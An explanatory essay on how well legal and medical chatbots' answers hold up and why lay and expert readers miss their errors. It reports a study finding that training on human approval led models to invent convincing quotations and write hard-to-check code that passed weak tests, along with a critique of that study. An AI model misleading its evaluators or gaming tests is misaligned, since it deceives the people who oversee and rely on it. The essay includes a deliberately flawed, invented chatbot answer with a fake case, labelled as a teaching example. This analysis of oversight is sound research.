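The researchers tested 28 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. Exam scores and case scores had a correlation of 0.817, on a scale where 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. With so few models, the true correlation is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from 0.563 to 0.928.

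The models were better at building an argument than at finding the right law to base it on. They averaged 72.6 for validity of argument and 66.9 for relevance of citation, and citation scored lower in all seven areas of law. The two lawyers also scored citations lower, by about five points, but they graded answers to only ten prompts, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues found five recurring ways in which case answers failed. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

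| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation mismatch | The cited law is irrelevant, outdated or too broad | A memo about a late eviction notice relies on a general rule about keeping promises |
| Condition omission | The answer skips something the rule requires, such as fault or causation | A hospital made a mistake, so the memo says it must pay, without asking whether the mistake caused the injury |
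| Fact extrapolation | The answer adds facts that nobody supplied | A brief mentions an inspection that is not in the file |
| Stance drift | The answer slips over to the other side | A brief for the tenant ends by agreeing with the landlord |
| Conclusion jump | The answer goes straight from a general rule to a result | "The law requires good faith, so the defendant is liable" |

One prompt asked the model to defend a court's refusal of a plaintiff's request for a second expert appraisal in a medical malpractice case. Chinese law requires more than disagreement with the first appraisal, such as a serious procedural fault or a conclusion that clearly lacks evidence. An answer by Qwen3 235B cited the right rule and got full marks for it. It then stated that the first appraisers had reviewed all the emergency records and electrocardiograms, which the prompt didn't say. The judge grading the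 answer gave it 3 out of 4 for argument and 1 for keeping to the facts. A client would see a correct rule applied confidently and in detail, but a lawyer who filed the answer would be telling the court things she had no evidence for.

LegalScope's cases are still easier than the ones lawyers handle. A real file may run to hundreds of pages and contain conflicting witness statements, while LegalScope's prompt gives the model a tidy summary.

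### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation of 0.817 is evidence that exam scores are useful for comparing models. For someone who knew only two models' exam scores, picking the higher-scoring one would be better than picking at random. But the correlation does not show whether either model is fit for legal work.

A correlation compares models with each other and doesn't measure how good any of them is. If a stricter grader took 30 points off every case score, the correlation would stay at 0.817, but the best model's score would drop from 93 to 63. Han and colleagues saw a similar shift while developing their scoring rules, when the same 200 answers averaged 76.8 under a lenient first version, 56.3 under a strict second one and 71.3 under the final one. None of these numbers comes with a threshold above which a lawyer could rely on the model.

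Despite the correlation, a model's exam score predicts its case score with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, based on the published scores. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but Grok 4.5 scored ten points higher on the cases. Six models scored above 80 on the exams, and three of them, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, were only average on the cases. However, the two lawyers placed the same three near the top in their small sample, so the error for these models may lie with the AI judge rather than the exam.

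Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Model size could similarly make scores on different benchmarks correlate, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis by a co-author of the review of 445 benchmarks, examined this problem. Psychologists infer abilities such as verbal reasoning from how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. When Kearns applied their method to a large set of benchmark results, the main "ability" it found was largely a stand-in for model size. A version that separately accounted for size fitted the data better, and it predicted results on tests that were not used to fit it better than existing methods based on size did.

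This is partly true of the LegalScope result. One small and very weak model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored far below the rest on both halves. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.72. In a side analysis of 14 models, Han and colleagues found that C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, correlated with case scores nearly as strongly (0.81) as the Chinese legal exam did (0.83). When they removed LLaMA, C-Eval's correlation dropped to −0.52 and the legal exam's to 0.62. Fourteen models are too few to settle much, but legal exam scores do seem to give some information about a model's legal work beyond its general strength.

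### Why people expect too much from a pass

People usually choose a chatbot by seeing it do something impressive and inferring what else it can do, rather than by studying correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this inference the human generalisation function and show that it can make a more capable model perform worse in use than a less capable one.

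In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better by any benchmark. But a user who sees the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will assume it can do easier ones. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong.

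To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, so they did not assume, for instance, that a model that knows television comedies can do arithmetic. They did generalise between tasks that looked related, and on those tasks the models could surprise them. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out how much of their extra income people spend, and then failed a basic sum.

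The researchers used these judgements to predict what people would expect of eight models, and checked the predictions against the models' real answers. GPT-4, the strongest model, matched expectations best for a user who would rely on a model if she thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who needed to be 99% sure. The differences in the second case were tiny, with all eight models between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are also old, and participants saw only one answer before judging. The study is better evidence that people generalise in predictable ways than that stronger models mislead them more.

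People tend to generalise from a success like passing the bar exam, because the exam looks closely related to legal work, and for humans it is. Failures could correct that impression. In the predictions that Vafa and colleagues collected, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations about another question, compared with 32% for a right one. But a wrong answer about a lease can lower a tenant's expectations only if she can tell that it is wrong.

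## Why readers miss the errors

If a hypothetical chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, its accuracy is 80%. A reader who notices one in ten of the errors will see 2 and think the chatbot is 98% accurate. A reader who notices eight in ten will see 16 and put the figure at 84%. Two careful people can therefore read the same answers and give a colleague opposite advice about the product.

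A better model can widen the disagreement. Suppose an update removes ten of the errors, most of them obvious. The first reader may now see no mistakes and think the chatbot is perfect, although one answer in ten is still wrong.

A reader can miss an error because she doesn't know enough to see it. A tenant may read that she has three days to pay her rent, for example, and not know that the state has changed the period to fourteen. A reader may also have the knowledge, or be able to get it in ten minutes, but not check. A remedy for one problem does little for the other. The tenant still won't know the law after being warned to be careful, and a link to the statute won't help a lawyer who doesn't open it.

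### What a lay reader has to go on

Someone who doesn't know the subject has to judge an answer by other signs, such as how well it reads, how sure it sounds and whether it cites any law. These signs can mislead in legal work, where bad answers are often well written. The failed answers that Han and colleagues examined in LegalScope cited plausible rules in fluent prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an extreme case from the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought the style and language of the models' written judgments were exceptionally good, but gave every model zero points for the legal provisions it had used.

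A chatbot's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 contract-law cases to three chatbots popular in India and asked each for a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT got 7 cases wrong and gave a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 of them. Perplexity did so for 9 of its 14 errors and Meta AI for all 19, so a user looking for low confidence would have found none of Meta AI's errors. The prompt probably raised the scores by telling the models to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

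Lay readers can feel more confident acting on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they don't know the source. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected two answers to each of 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, one from GPT-4o and one from a specialist lawyer. Participants read nine answers of each kind and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Fifty people who did not know the source gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second group of 78, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Among 50 people who saw a label naming the source, the ratings did not differ significantly.

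One question came from a homeowner whose council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. GPT-4o advised complying with the council and cited two sections of planning law. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is a listed building or stands in a conservation area or national park. GPT-4o had accepted the homeowner's premise that the fence needed permission, and nothing in the wording of its answer would lead a lay reader to question that.

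Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so their experiments measure preference rather than missed errors. The preference was slight, half a point or less on a nine-point scale. The lawyers were three unpaid volunteers who wrote one-paragraph summaries, which lawyers rarely give to clients.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring missed errors. The researchers took patients' questions from an online health service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then showed 96 lay people a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate GPT-3 answers and inaccurate ones, without naming the source. The participants judged 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers to be valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate ones and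 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

These readers therefore rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers, which puts them close to the reader who notices one error in ten. They also rejected 5% of the accurate ones, so some of the 13% may have been luck. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so that group covers a range. The doctors had also typed short and sometimes garbled replies, which participants found harder to understand than GPT-3's. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds more cautious.

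Current models make far fewer medical errors than GPT-3, but the experiment is mainly about readers, whose medical knowledge has not improved since 2024.

### Training a model on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If raters can't see certain errors, this training doesn't penalize those errors and may reward answers that hide them.

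*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. It used two small models. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge each answer in three minutes, and ten students with programming experience to judge each program in ten minutes. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but after it the reviewers accepted many more of the wrong answers and programs.

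| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Ratings from people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Votes from Chatbot Arena users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing quotations and stopped contradicting itself within an argument. The second wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests a reviewer had time to write.

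This evidence was alarming, but the training had serious faults. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the texts. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain models for the other two set-ups, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

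The reviewers' judgements are still informative about readers. The reviewers had three minutes with texts that averaged around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly a quarter of an hour's reading, and they accepted about two thirds of the well-argued wrong answers. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, but it may be more relevant to specialist subjects than to everyday ones. A person who votes on two legal answers without knowing the law is in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the text.

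### The precedent of machine translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem before general-purpose chatbots existed. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. The team based this claim on scores that bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, gave to single sentences. The scores did not differ significantly between the system and a human translator.

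For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the same translations. The researchers were native Chinese speakers working in an English-speaking country, so they could read both languages. Both groups ranked the human translation first, but the professionals saw a gap between human and machine translation that was nearly three times as large, and only their result was statistically significant. The study had only five raters, so this is suggestive at best.

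Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) provide much stronger evidence in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They collected ten English versions of 155 Chinese news documents, two by human translators and eight by machines, and had both crowd workers and professional translators rate them from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found. The table gives the resulting ranks for five of the ten versions, and the ranks from that year's official competition, which also used crowd workers. The competition ranked only nine versions because it used the first human translation as its reference.

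| Version | Official crowd rating | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translator B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| THUNLP | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| Online-B | 5th | 10th | 10th | 10th |

Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, whether they rated the translations or marked errors in them. Crowd workers using the same rating scale gave all ten versions nearly the same score, between 4.83 and 5.11, and ranked a machine's version first. Each sentence got three professional ratings but only one crowd rating, so some of the disorder in the crowd's ranking is probably noise. But more crowd ratings would not have helped if the crowd workers could not see the errors.

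Earlier studies found that crowd workers could judge machine translation well enough, but those studies used older systems, whose mistakes anyone could see. As the systems became more fluent, the obvious mistakes disappeared, and the crowd workers' scores no longer separated good translations from better ones.

Expertise alone was not enough either. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether Microsoft's machine translation or a human's better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. On single sentences, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. In one article, the machine had given the same app three different names, each of which looked fine in its own sentence. Contracts have similar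 errors, such as a sensible clause that contradicts another ten pages later.

### Facts the user leaves out

Readers sometimes miss an error because their question left out a fact that matters. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late delivery lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may point her to the right paragraph. But if she had emailed the supplier agreeing to wait another week, the advice could change, and she may not think to mention the email. She could then check every sentence of the answer and find nothing wrong, because the answer would be correct if she hadn't sent the email.

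A small experiment supports the lawyer's point. *LexPilot* (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read the facts of each real civil case. The students then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%, in messages of similar length. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate. Real clients also know their own story better than these students did, but they may be upset or reluctant to mention facts that make them look bad.

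The largest study of this problem is medical. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three chatbots. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Three doctors wrote the ten situations and agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

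The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full description. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. The chatbot users were also no better than the control group at deciding what to do next, though the models alone were not very good at this either, at 56.3%.

The transcripts help show where the loss occurred. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost because users never gave the model the right facts or it misread them, and another 35 because users saw the right suggestion but did not adopt it. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions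 per conversation, about a third of them correct. The users' final lists were barely more accurate, which means users were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither had any way to know that the other had received the opposite advice.

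The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Testers should use real people to find out. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those with humans, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. In Vals AI's test of legal help, GPT-5 played the client, so the chatbots' scores may also be too high.

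### Experts who do not check

The lawyers who cited fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* knew enough to find their mistake. One of them, who had practiced for about thirty years, used ChatGPT to look for precedents for an injured client's suit against an airline. He asked whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers over the brief.

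Such filings continued despite the publicity. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Charlotin's database contained more than 2,000 court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Most involve people without lawyers, who may not know where to look up a case, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, who do know. The database cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and it includes only the fabrications that someone caught.

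It also consists largely of the easiest errors to catch. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions a court had set aside. A busy lawyer who confirms only that each case exists will miss all of these errors.

John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India, and 52.6% said they only "sometimes" verified what a chatbot told them. Almost four in five had come across an invented case, and 81.6% knew that submitting one to a court could lead to contempt proceedings. Students who had come across several invented cases rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. The researchers suggest that coming across invented cases teaches students to check, but checking could equally be how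 students find them, since those who never look up a citation won't discover that it is invented. The survey relied on students' own reports and did not test whether they could spot an error.

Experiments can separate these explanations by deliberately exposing people to wrong advice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. The consultants were capable of solving the problem, but seeing a plausible answer made them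 less likely to do so. The study helped popularise the word "jagged" for AI's uneven ability across tasks.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which radiologists did worse still. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they accepted many errors that they would probably have avoided on their own. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the readers, and real products should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

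Wrong advice can also leave professionals worse off than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI suggestions made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect ones pushed accuracy below what participants managed unaided. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. This is a problem in law, where checking one sentence can mean reading a forty-page judgment.

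However, doctors do not always follow a chatbot's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Some of the physicians must have had good advice and not used it. Telling professionals to trust chatbots less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. They have to check the answers to know which ones to doubt.

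### Can non-experts be helped?

If lay readers miss errors because they lack knowledge, perhaps a product can supply it. The simplest aid is a link to the source, which will expose an invented case but not an issue the chatbot missed. Davies notes that a client who finds a real case on a court's website may feel reassured, although only a closer reading would show whether the judge said what the chatbot claims.

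Even a doctor who sees the reasoning behind a suggestion may miss its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

A second model can act as a critic and list possible flaws in the first one's answer. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone, but they were programmers. A tenant who receives five objections to a legal answer, two of them mistaken, would have to settle five legal questions to find out which objections are valid.

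In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a non-expert decides between them. Researchers hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read but the debaters could quote. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In a similar experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

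These improvements are large, but they came on a convenient kind of question. Each question had two possible answers, one of them right, and both sides could quote from the text that contained the evidence. A client's dispute may have several defensible answers, and nobody may have the decisive email on file. Wen and colleagues also observe that most research on such aids has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people need help with.

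In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test any aid of this kind, now known as "sandwiching". The researcher chooses a task on which the model knows more than non-experts but less than experts, so that it sits between the two groups. The non-experts try to get the best answers they can from the model, using critics, debates or anything else except expert help. The experts then grade the answers. If the non-experts' answers are as good as the experts' own, the aid has worked, and there is some reason to trust it on questions where no expert is available.

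Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a first version in 2022 in which participants could simply chat with an unreliable chatbot. The participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

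The medical study by Bean and colleagues has the same structure, although it was not designed to test sandwiching. Doctors set the correct answers, members of the public tried to reach them, and the chatbots had more medical knowledge than the public. The study is larger (1,298 participants) and more recent (February 2026), and its result was the opposite. People with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people without one, and far worse than the chatbot alone.

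The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the question. Bowman's participants had a complete written question and a short list of answers, which they could copy into the chat. Bean's participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and then choose among suggestions without such a list. A person with a legal problem is in the same position as Bean's participants. Debates and critics have worked on written questions, but this is weak evidence that they would help her until someone tests them with users who have to describe their own problems.

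A chatbot that asked for the missing facts would solve part of this problem, and *LexPilot* tests models on that skill. But it would not help users recognise the right suggestion, and their failure to do so was the largest source of error in the medical study. Testing would also still require experts. In that study, seven doctors had to agree on a course of action and draw up lists of conditions before anyone could tell that most of the 1,298 participants had got the answer wrong.

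## How a lawyer checks a chatbot's answer

In this invented example, a tenant has rented a flat in Leeds from a private landlord since 1 March 2026. On 20 November he gives her a letter headed "Section 21 notice", in which he says he is selling the flat and tells her to leave by 20 January 2027. In early December she describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she has to go. The chatbot's answer, which follows, is also invented, but the law in the rest of the example is the current law of England.

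> Your landlord can end your tenancy without giving a reason by serving a section 21 notice under the Housing Act 1988. He must give you at least two months' notice, and he has. According to the government's guide to eviction, tenants must leave by the date in the notice, and in *Ottershaw v Pell* (2019) the Court of Appeal held that a tenant who stays on is trespassing. I would plan to move out by 20 January. If you need longer, you could offer your landlord a later leaving date and confirm it in writing, which will keep things friendly and help you avoid court costs.

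The answer is easy to read, sounds considerate and gives a source for nearly every claim. It also has more mistakes than a good chatbot would make today. A chatbot with web search, for example, would probably discover that section 21 notices no longer exist. This example includes extra mistakes so that a lawyer has something to find at each stage of the check.

| Question | Knowledge needed | Could a search tool answer it? |
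|---|---|---|
| Does each source exist? | Where to look up a case or statute | Nearly always |
| Does the source support the claim? | How to read a judgment | It can fetch the text, but someone has to compare the two |
| Is the rule still in force? | When changes took effect, and which older cases they left alone | Often, if its documents are current |
| Does it bind this court? | The ranking of courts, and which country's law applies | Partly |
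| Which facts did the answer assume? | Which facts would change the result | No, but a chatbot could ask the client |
| Which issue or deadline is missing? | The whole procedure, from notice to eviction | Only with the help of an expert's checklist |
| Would following the advice hurt the client? | What she wants and what she could lose | No |

### Working through the answer

The Housing Act 1988 and the government guide exist, but *Ottershaw v Pell* does not. Anyone can discover this by searching a case database. A free American service that Hicks describes checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million on file. Databases don't hold every minor ruling, so a missing case isn't always invented, but a 2019 Court of Appeal judgment should be easy to find.

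The guide, *Evicting tenants in England*, contradicts the claim that cites it. A tenant does not have to leave during the notice period, and if she stays after it ends, the landlord has to ask a court for a possession order. The passage is a few lines long, so a second program could probably detect the contradiction. Court judgments are harder to check, because judges describe each side's position before giving their own. One research tool that Magesh and colleagues tested reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

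Section 21 let landlords evict tenants without giving a reason until 1 May 2026, when the Renters' Rights Act took effect. The landlord's letter is therefore not a valid section 21 notice. But the answer "Section 21 has been abolished" is incomplete. According to *Giving notice of possession to tenants before 1 May 2026*, landlords with an older notice had until 31 July to start a court claim, and claims started in time continue under the old rules. A tenant whose landlord went to court in June on an older notice could still lose her home under section 21.

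A county court would hear any claim against the Leeds tenant. It would have to follow a Court of Appeal ruling on the same point, but not a ruling by another county court, and a Scottish decision would concern different legislation. A search tool can usually identify the court that gave a judgment. Telling which of the judge's remarks were necessary to the decision takes more legal training, and it matters because the other remarks don't bind anyone. Early chatbots often failed at a more basic level. In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie put six typical questions from their free law clinic at the Open University to four chatbots. The first answers often relied on American law without making this clear, and for most of the questions the two lecturers had to ask specifically for English law.

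The answer also assumes facts the tenant never mentioned. *Renters' Rights Act overview for tenants* notes that different rules apply to lodgers, people in student halls, and anyone renting from a council or housing association. The tenant said her landlord was private, but not whether he lives in the flat. If he does, she is a lodger and may have far less protection. Any rent arrears matter too, because a landlord who is owed three months' rent can use a faster procedure that needs only four weeks' notice. No database contains these facts. A lawyer would ask the tenant about them because lawyers know which details of someone's housing could change the result.

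The most serious omission is that the landlord can start again. He can serve a section 8 notice, which must give a legal reason (a "ground") for eviction, such as selling the flat. That ground requires four months' notice on Form 3A. According to *Notices of possession served from 1 May 2026*, a landlord who wants to sell may give this notice during the first twelve months of a tenancy but may not start the court process until those months are over. If he served it on 7 December, it would run until 7 April 2027, and he could then go to court.

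The February 2026 version of *Grounds for possession*, an official guide for landlords, is worded differently. It says that during the first twelve months, a landlord may not ask a tenant to leave because of a sale. On that reading, the landlord could not give notice until March or go to court until July. A chatbot could cite either page accurately and still give the tenant a date that was wrong by almost three months. A careful lawyer would settle the point by reading the Act.

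The tenant also needs to know that she will have 14 days to return a defence form once the court sends her the landlord's claim. Her written notice already qualifies her for free legal advice. With few exceptions, the court will not order her to leave if the landlord has mishandled her deposit. A checklist can help with such omissions. *Section 8 court hearings*, from the housing charity Shelter, tells tenants to check the form, the deposit, the grounds, and whether the landlord can still use the notice. But a tenant has to know which checklist she needs, and this one covers section 8, while her letter is headed "Section 21".

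Finally, the lawyer considers what would happen if the tenant did as she was told. By leaving on 20 January, she would give up her home eleven weeks before the landlord could apply to a court. If she then asked the council for housing, it might decide that she had made herself homeless, which can reduce the help she gets. The suggestion about a later leaving date may be the most dangerous part of the answer, because a landlord and tenant can end a tenancy by agreement. If she signed such an agreement, it could end her tenancy even though the notice could not.

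Leaving might still be the right choice. If she was hoping to move anyway, the faulty notice puts her in a good position to bargain, perhaps for help with moving costs. A lawyer can't tell which advice is better without asking her what she wants.

Many tenants don't have a lawyer to run this check. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that two social housing tenants who could not afford lawyers won an appeal with the help of AI legal software. Tenants may therefore have good reason to use such tools, despite the Leeds example. But the invented answer in that example left out what was probably the most useful thing a chatbot could have told the tenant, that free legal advice was available to her immediately.

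### Questions designed to find errors

Checking one answer shows a lawyer only whether she can use that answer. To find out how far she can trust the chatbot in her field, it is usually faster to ask questions it is likely to get wrong than to ask ordinary ones and wait for a mistake. She can base such questions on the tenancy.

| Technique | Example | What a sound answer would include |
|---|---|---|
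| Change one decisive fact | The same letter, but the landlord lives in the flat | She is probably a lodger, and different rules apply |
| Insert a false premise | "My fixed term ends in February, so do I have to leave then?" | Assured tenancies, the usual kind of private tenancy, no longer have end dates |
| Ask for the opposing argument | "Make the landlord's best case" | This letter won't work, but he can serve a section 8 notice now |
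| Ask about a recent amendment | "How much monthly rent must I owe before the court has to evict me?" | Three months' rent, which is more than before May 2026 |
| Ask a question whose popular answer is wrong | "The date in the notice has passed. Am I trespassing?" | No, because the landlord needs a court order |

These questions expose flaws because a language model is most reliable where much of its training text agrees on the right answer, and each question covers a point where the most common answer is wrong or incomplete. An expert knows these points because clients and junior colleagues get them wrong too.

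Changing one fact also makes grading easier. If the law gives different results for two versions of a question and the chatbot gives the same result for both, at least one answer must be wrong, however good the reasoning sounds. Asking for the opposing argument is less conclusive, since a good lawyer can argue either side. But if a chatbot says the tenant will certainly win and then, when asked for the opposing argument, says the landlord certainly will, its certainty is no evidence that either answer is right.

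Writing such questions takes care. A tester might change the date on the tenant's letter to 20 April 2026, expecting the chatbot to call the notice valid under the old rules. But those rules required a tenancy to have lasted at least four months before the landlord gave a section 21 notice, and the tenant had been in the flat for seven weeks. A tester who had forgotten this requirement would mark a chatbot wrong for correctly calling the notice invalid.

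Early chatbots were well known for accepting false premises. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked models questions with false premises, such as one about the dissent of a judge who had not dissented, and found that the models often accepted the premise and made up an answer. This is especially dangerous for people without lawyers, because their questions are more likely to contain a mistake about the law.

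### What the failure rate means

A high failure rate on questions like these is easy to misread. Suppose an invented chatbot gets 50% of questions about recently changed law wrong, and 4% of all others. If recent changes come up in 2% of ordinary questions, its overall error rate in ordinary use is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.049

or about 5%. A tester who asked ordinary questions would need about twenty, on average, to find the first error. One who asked only about recent changes would need two. That is why experts can find flaws in an afternoon that a user might not meet for weeks.

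If half the questions on the tester's list are about recent changes, the failure rate is 27%, more than five times the rate in ordinary use. That figure is correct for the list. It could even be too low for a housing adviser in England in late 2026, since most of her questions will involve the new Act.

Informal testing is also biased because people remember and publish the failures. If a chatbot gets a certain kind of question wrong one time in ten, a tester who tries ten versions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. A screenshot of that failure proves that the chatbot can make the mistake, but not how often it does.

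Testers can remove this second bias by finalizing the questions before they see any answers and reporting every result. The first bias remains because someone still has to choose the questions.

### A test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues took this precaution on 22 March 2024, publicly registering their questions and study plan before putting the questions to the tools. They had already tried one question, about abortion law. Because of this preregistration, they could not later drop questions that the tools answered well. They did reword a few to get more factual answers, but this barely affected the results.

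There were 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research questions, some from bar-exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or time, such as whether employers in one group of states have to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, like the author of an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. In one, the user wanted a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

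The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for whether its statements were true and then for whether its sources supported them. An answer counted as accurate if it passed both tests, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave true statements without a source. All other answers counted as hallucinations. Another grader, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original result 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1.

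| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
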